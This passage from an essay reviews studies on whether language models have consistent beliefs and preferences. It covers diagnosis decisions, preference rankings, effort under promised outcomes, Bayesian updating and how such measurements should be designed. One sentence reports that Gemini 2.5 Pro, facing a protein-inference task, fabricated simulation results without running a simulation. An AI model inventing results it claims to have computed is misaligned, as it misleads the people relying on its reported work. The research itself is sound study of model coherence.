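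If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, also knowing its decision should not help predict illness. Suppose a model states 0.3 for many patients but diagnoses only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the 0.3 left out. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed this test, though often by a small amount. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the other models, and the uncertainty range for two of the other models included zero.

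The second test was whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The other six were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed level but never moved the wrong way.

The first test's result has two possible explanations because the probability and the decision came from separate contexts. The stated probability may leave out information the model has. Or one instance may have reasoned to a probability of 0.3 and reported it, while another reached 0.6 and diagnosed the illness. If both had picked up real clues, the diagnosis would add information even though one instance reported its own credence accurately and the other acted on its own. The experimenters would then have combined one instance's belief with another's choice, much as the friend with the umbrella combined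 Tuesday's credences with Monday's utilities.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability matched the average of the probabilities it would give given each possible answer to a further question about the patient, weighted by how likely it thought each answer was. The gap was typically much larger for the models than for a standard statistical predictor. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one, so a stated probability can predict a model's choices well and still be inconsistent with its other probabilities.

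### Rankings of outcomes

The best-known evidence for utilities in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a horse, and fitted a single utility function to the choices. According to a summary by Ajayi and colleagues, the preferences were transitive and stable when questions were repeated, and larger models had more coherent preferences. This test of coherence pools many separate choices, so its results depend on preferences staying constant from one choice to the next, as they do in experiments on people.

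Ajayi and colleagues doubt that a good fit to a fixed list of choices means much. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three less attractive and three more attractive variations on each, giving seven versions. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, in separate queries. If a model has coherent preferences, making an outcome more attractive should never make the model less likely to choose it.

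On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step sequences passed. The lowest score was 10.1 per cent, for a model that had completed only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models chose directly between two steps of a sequence, they preferred the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. So a model may prefer step 5 to step 4, and still choose step 4 more often than step 5 when each is compared with the same third outcome.

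The test is strict because a sequence fails if the rate drops anywhere along the ladder, and one changed answer in 20 moves a rate by 0.05. A curve that only moves in one direction accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average, so most sequences had a clear trend with local reversals. Enabling reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one, which is evidence against a simple link between size and coherence. However, companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

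Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the rankings affect anything besides choices between outcomes. They fitted seven models' utilities for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The work was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. Judges who didn't know about the promised outcome compared pieces written for high-ranked outcomes with pieces written for low-ranked ones.

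| Comparison | How often the first version won | Clear effects in 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to make an effort, or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| Told it was "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could clearly do better work, and the judges, also language models, could recognise it, but promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference. Promising to fund something harmful did make the work worse than promising nothing, so the models didn't ignore the sponsor.

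A person with a real preference might behave the same way if she thought the sponsor was fictional. Suppose she prefers one outcome to another by 10 units, extra effort would raise her chance of winning by 0.2, and her credence that the sponsor will pay is 0.01. Her extra effort is then worth only 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 units more when the prize is the better outcome. Zhou and Ackerman's result therefore doesn't show that the models lack the fitted utilities, because disbelief in the promise would also explain it. But it undermines the inference that a model with a coherent ranking will work toward its preferred outcomes in other settings.

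### Costs inferred from diagnoses

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), the group behind the study of diagnoses, used the same models and problems to work out both a probability function and a utility function. They took each model's stated probability of illness, p, as its belief and estimated the losses it assigned to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. On their account, deferring has a fixed loss, the expected loss from diagnosing the illness is (1 − p) × the loss from a false alarm, and the expected loss from ruling it out is p × the loss from missing it.

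Suppose these losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling the illness out, so the model should defer. At p = 0.6, diagnosing is best, with an expected loss of 0.4.

The fitted costs correctly predicted between 61 and 82 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models to state their own costs, those costs predicted only 24 to 60 per cent. The higher figures need some care, because several models deferred almost every time on some problems, which a very low cost of deferring is enough to predict.

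The researchers then added the true probability of illness to the prompt. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, replacing p and keeping the fitted costs would have predicted how much the decisions improved. But predicted and actual improvements had a weak negative correlation of −0.26. The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers also re-estimated the costs from the new decisions. With the probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly, so a change meant to affect only their beliefs also affected their apparent desires.

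As in the earlier study, beliefs and decisions came from separate contexts. Yamin and colleagues checked whether unreliable reports of belief could distort the cost ratios. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the typical ratios by no more than 2.5 per cent.

### Revising probabilities during a conversation

We can check whether someone has updated correctly by writing Bayes' theorem in terms of odds. The odds of A after learning E should be the old odds multiplied by P(E given A) / P(E given not-A). For the commuter who learned of the overrun, the new odds are (0.6/0.4) × (2/3)/(1/4) = 4, which corresponds to the same credence of 0.8 as before.

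*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a score for how well models satisfy Bayes' theorem when they receive evidence in a prompt. Among models from five families that had only been pretrained, larger and more capable ones scored better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the score to each step of a game and applies it to both the probabilities in a model's answers and those that a simple statistical tool estimates from its internal activity. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's later probabilities with those implied by its earlier ones.

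In one test, Filbry and colleagues supplied the starting probabilities themselves. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the model how likely each result was for each class. The model saw the results so far and gave a probability for each class. The models' answers were almost exact with reasoning, but were soon far from correct without it. In a harder version that had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but made up the results without running one. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

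This shows that a model can calculate what conditionalization requires, but a student can do the same in an exam about imaginary proteins without changing her own beliefs. A second test came closer to the model's own beliefs. In a game of 20 questions about animals, the researchers calculated the correct update from the model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. But the researchers refreshed the list of possible animals every round and began by treating all of them as equally likely, so the starting credences came partly from the researchers.

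Other studies look for changes in belief that an agent could have predicted. Someone who plans to conditionalize expects no change in her credence on average, which mathematicians call the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) has a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The probabilities of the answers drifted in the early rounds, violating the martingale property, although the model had received nothing new except its own words. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies related tests to models that choose experiments. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, as if those results had overwritten most of the models' earlier beliefs. Later changes were closer to what the tests require.

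### What a study would have to hold fixed

The studies answer different questions, and most of them combine answers from instances that never shared a conversation.

| Study | What it tests | Separate contexts? |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Stability across wordings | Yes, except for instances with shared reasoning |
| Yamin and colleagues, on stated beliefs | Fit between beliefs and decisions | Yes |
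| Filbry and colleagues, on Dutch books | Coherence at one time | Both ways |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Coherence of preferences, stability over repetition | Yes |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Coherence across related outcomes | Yes |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Effect of preferences on other work | Yes |
| Yamin and colleagues, on costs | Fit between beliefs, costs and decisions | Yes |
| Filbry and colleagues, on proteins | Change as evidence arrives | No |

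To measure the probability and utility functions of one instance at one time, a researcher would have to fix the weights, the temperature, any instructions that set up a character, and every word of the conversation up to that point. She could then make hundreds of copies and ask each only one question, so that no copy could adjust its answer to fit another's. Some questions would ask for the probabilities of related propositions, such as rain, no rain, and rain with wind. Others would offer choices between gambles, as Ramsey did. She would need to repeat each question to see how much the answers vary by chance, and to word it in several ways because a question adds text to the conversation and may change the belief it asks about, as offering a bet can with people.

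Reasoning makes this harder, because each copy that reasons before it answers moves on to a later state that the others don't share. Preventing the copies from reasoning leaves out the process that made the models in Filbry's tests much more accurate. A compromise is to let the model reason first and then copy it. Smolin and Wilder came closest to this in the experiment where they put all 16 prompts to instances with the same reasoning. To recover both the probability function and the utility function, they would have needed more than one uncertain proposition per case and a range of prizes.

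To test conditionalization, the researcher could ask some copies how likely the train is to be late if the track work overruns, tell other copies that it has overrun, and compare their answers. She would also have to measure the utilities again, since the medical study found that a message about probabilities can change how a model weighs its options. If identical copies gave answers anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, she would have to decide whether the spread was noise around one credence or a sign that the agent has no exact credence.
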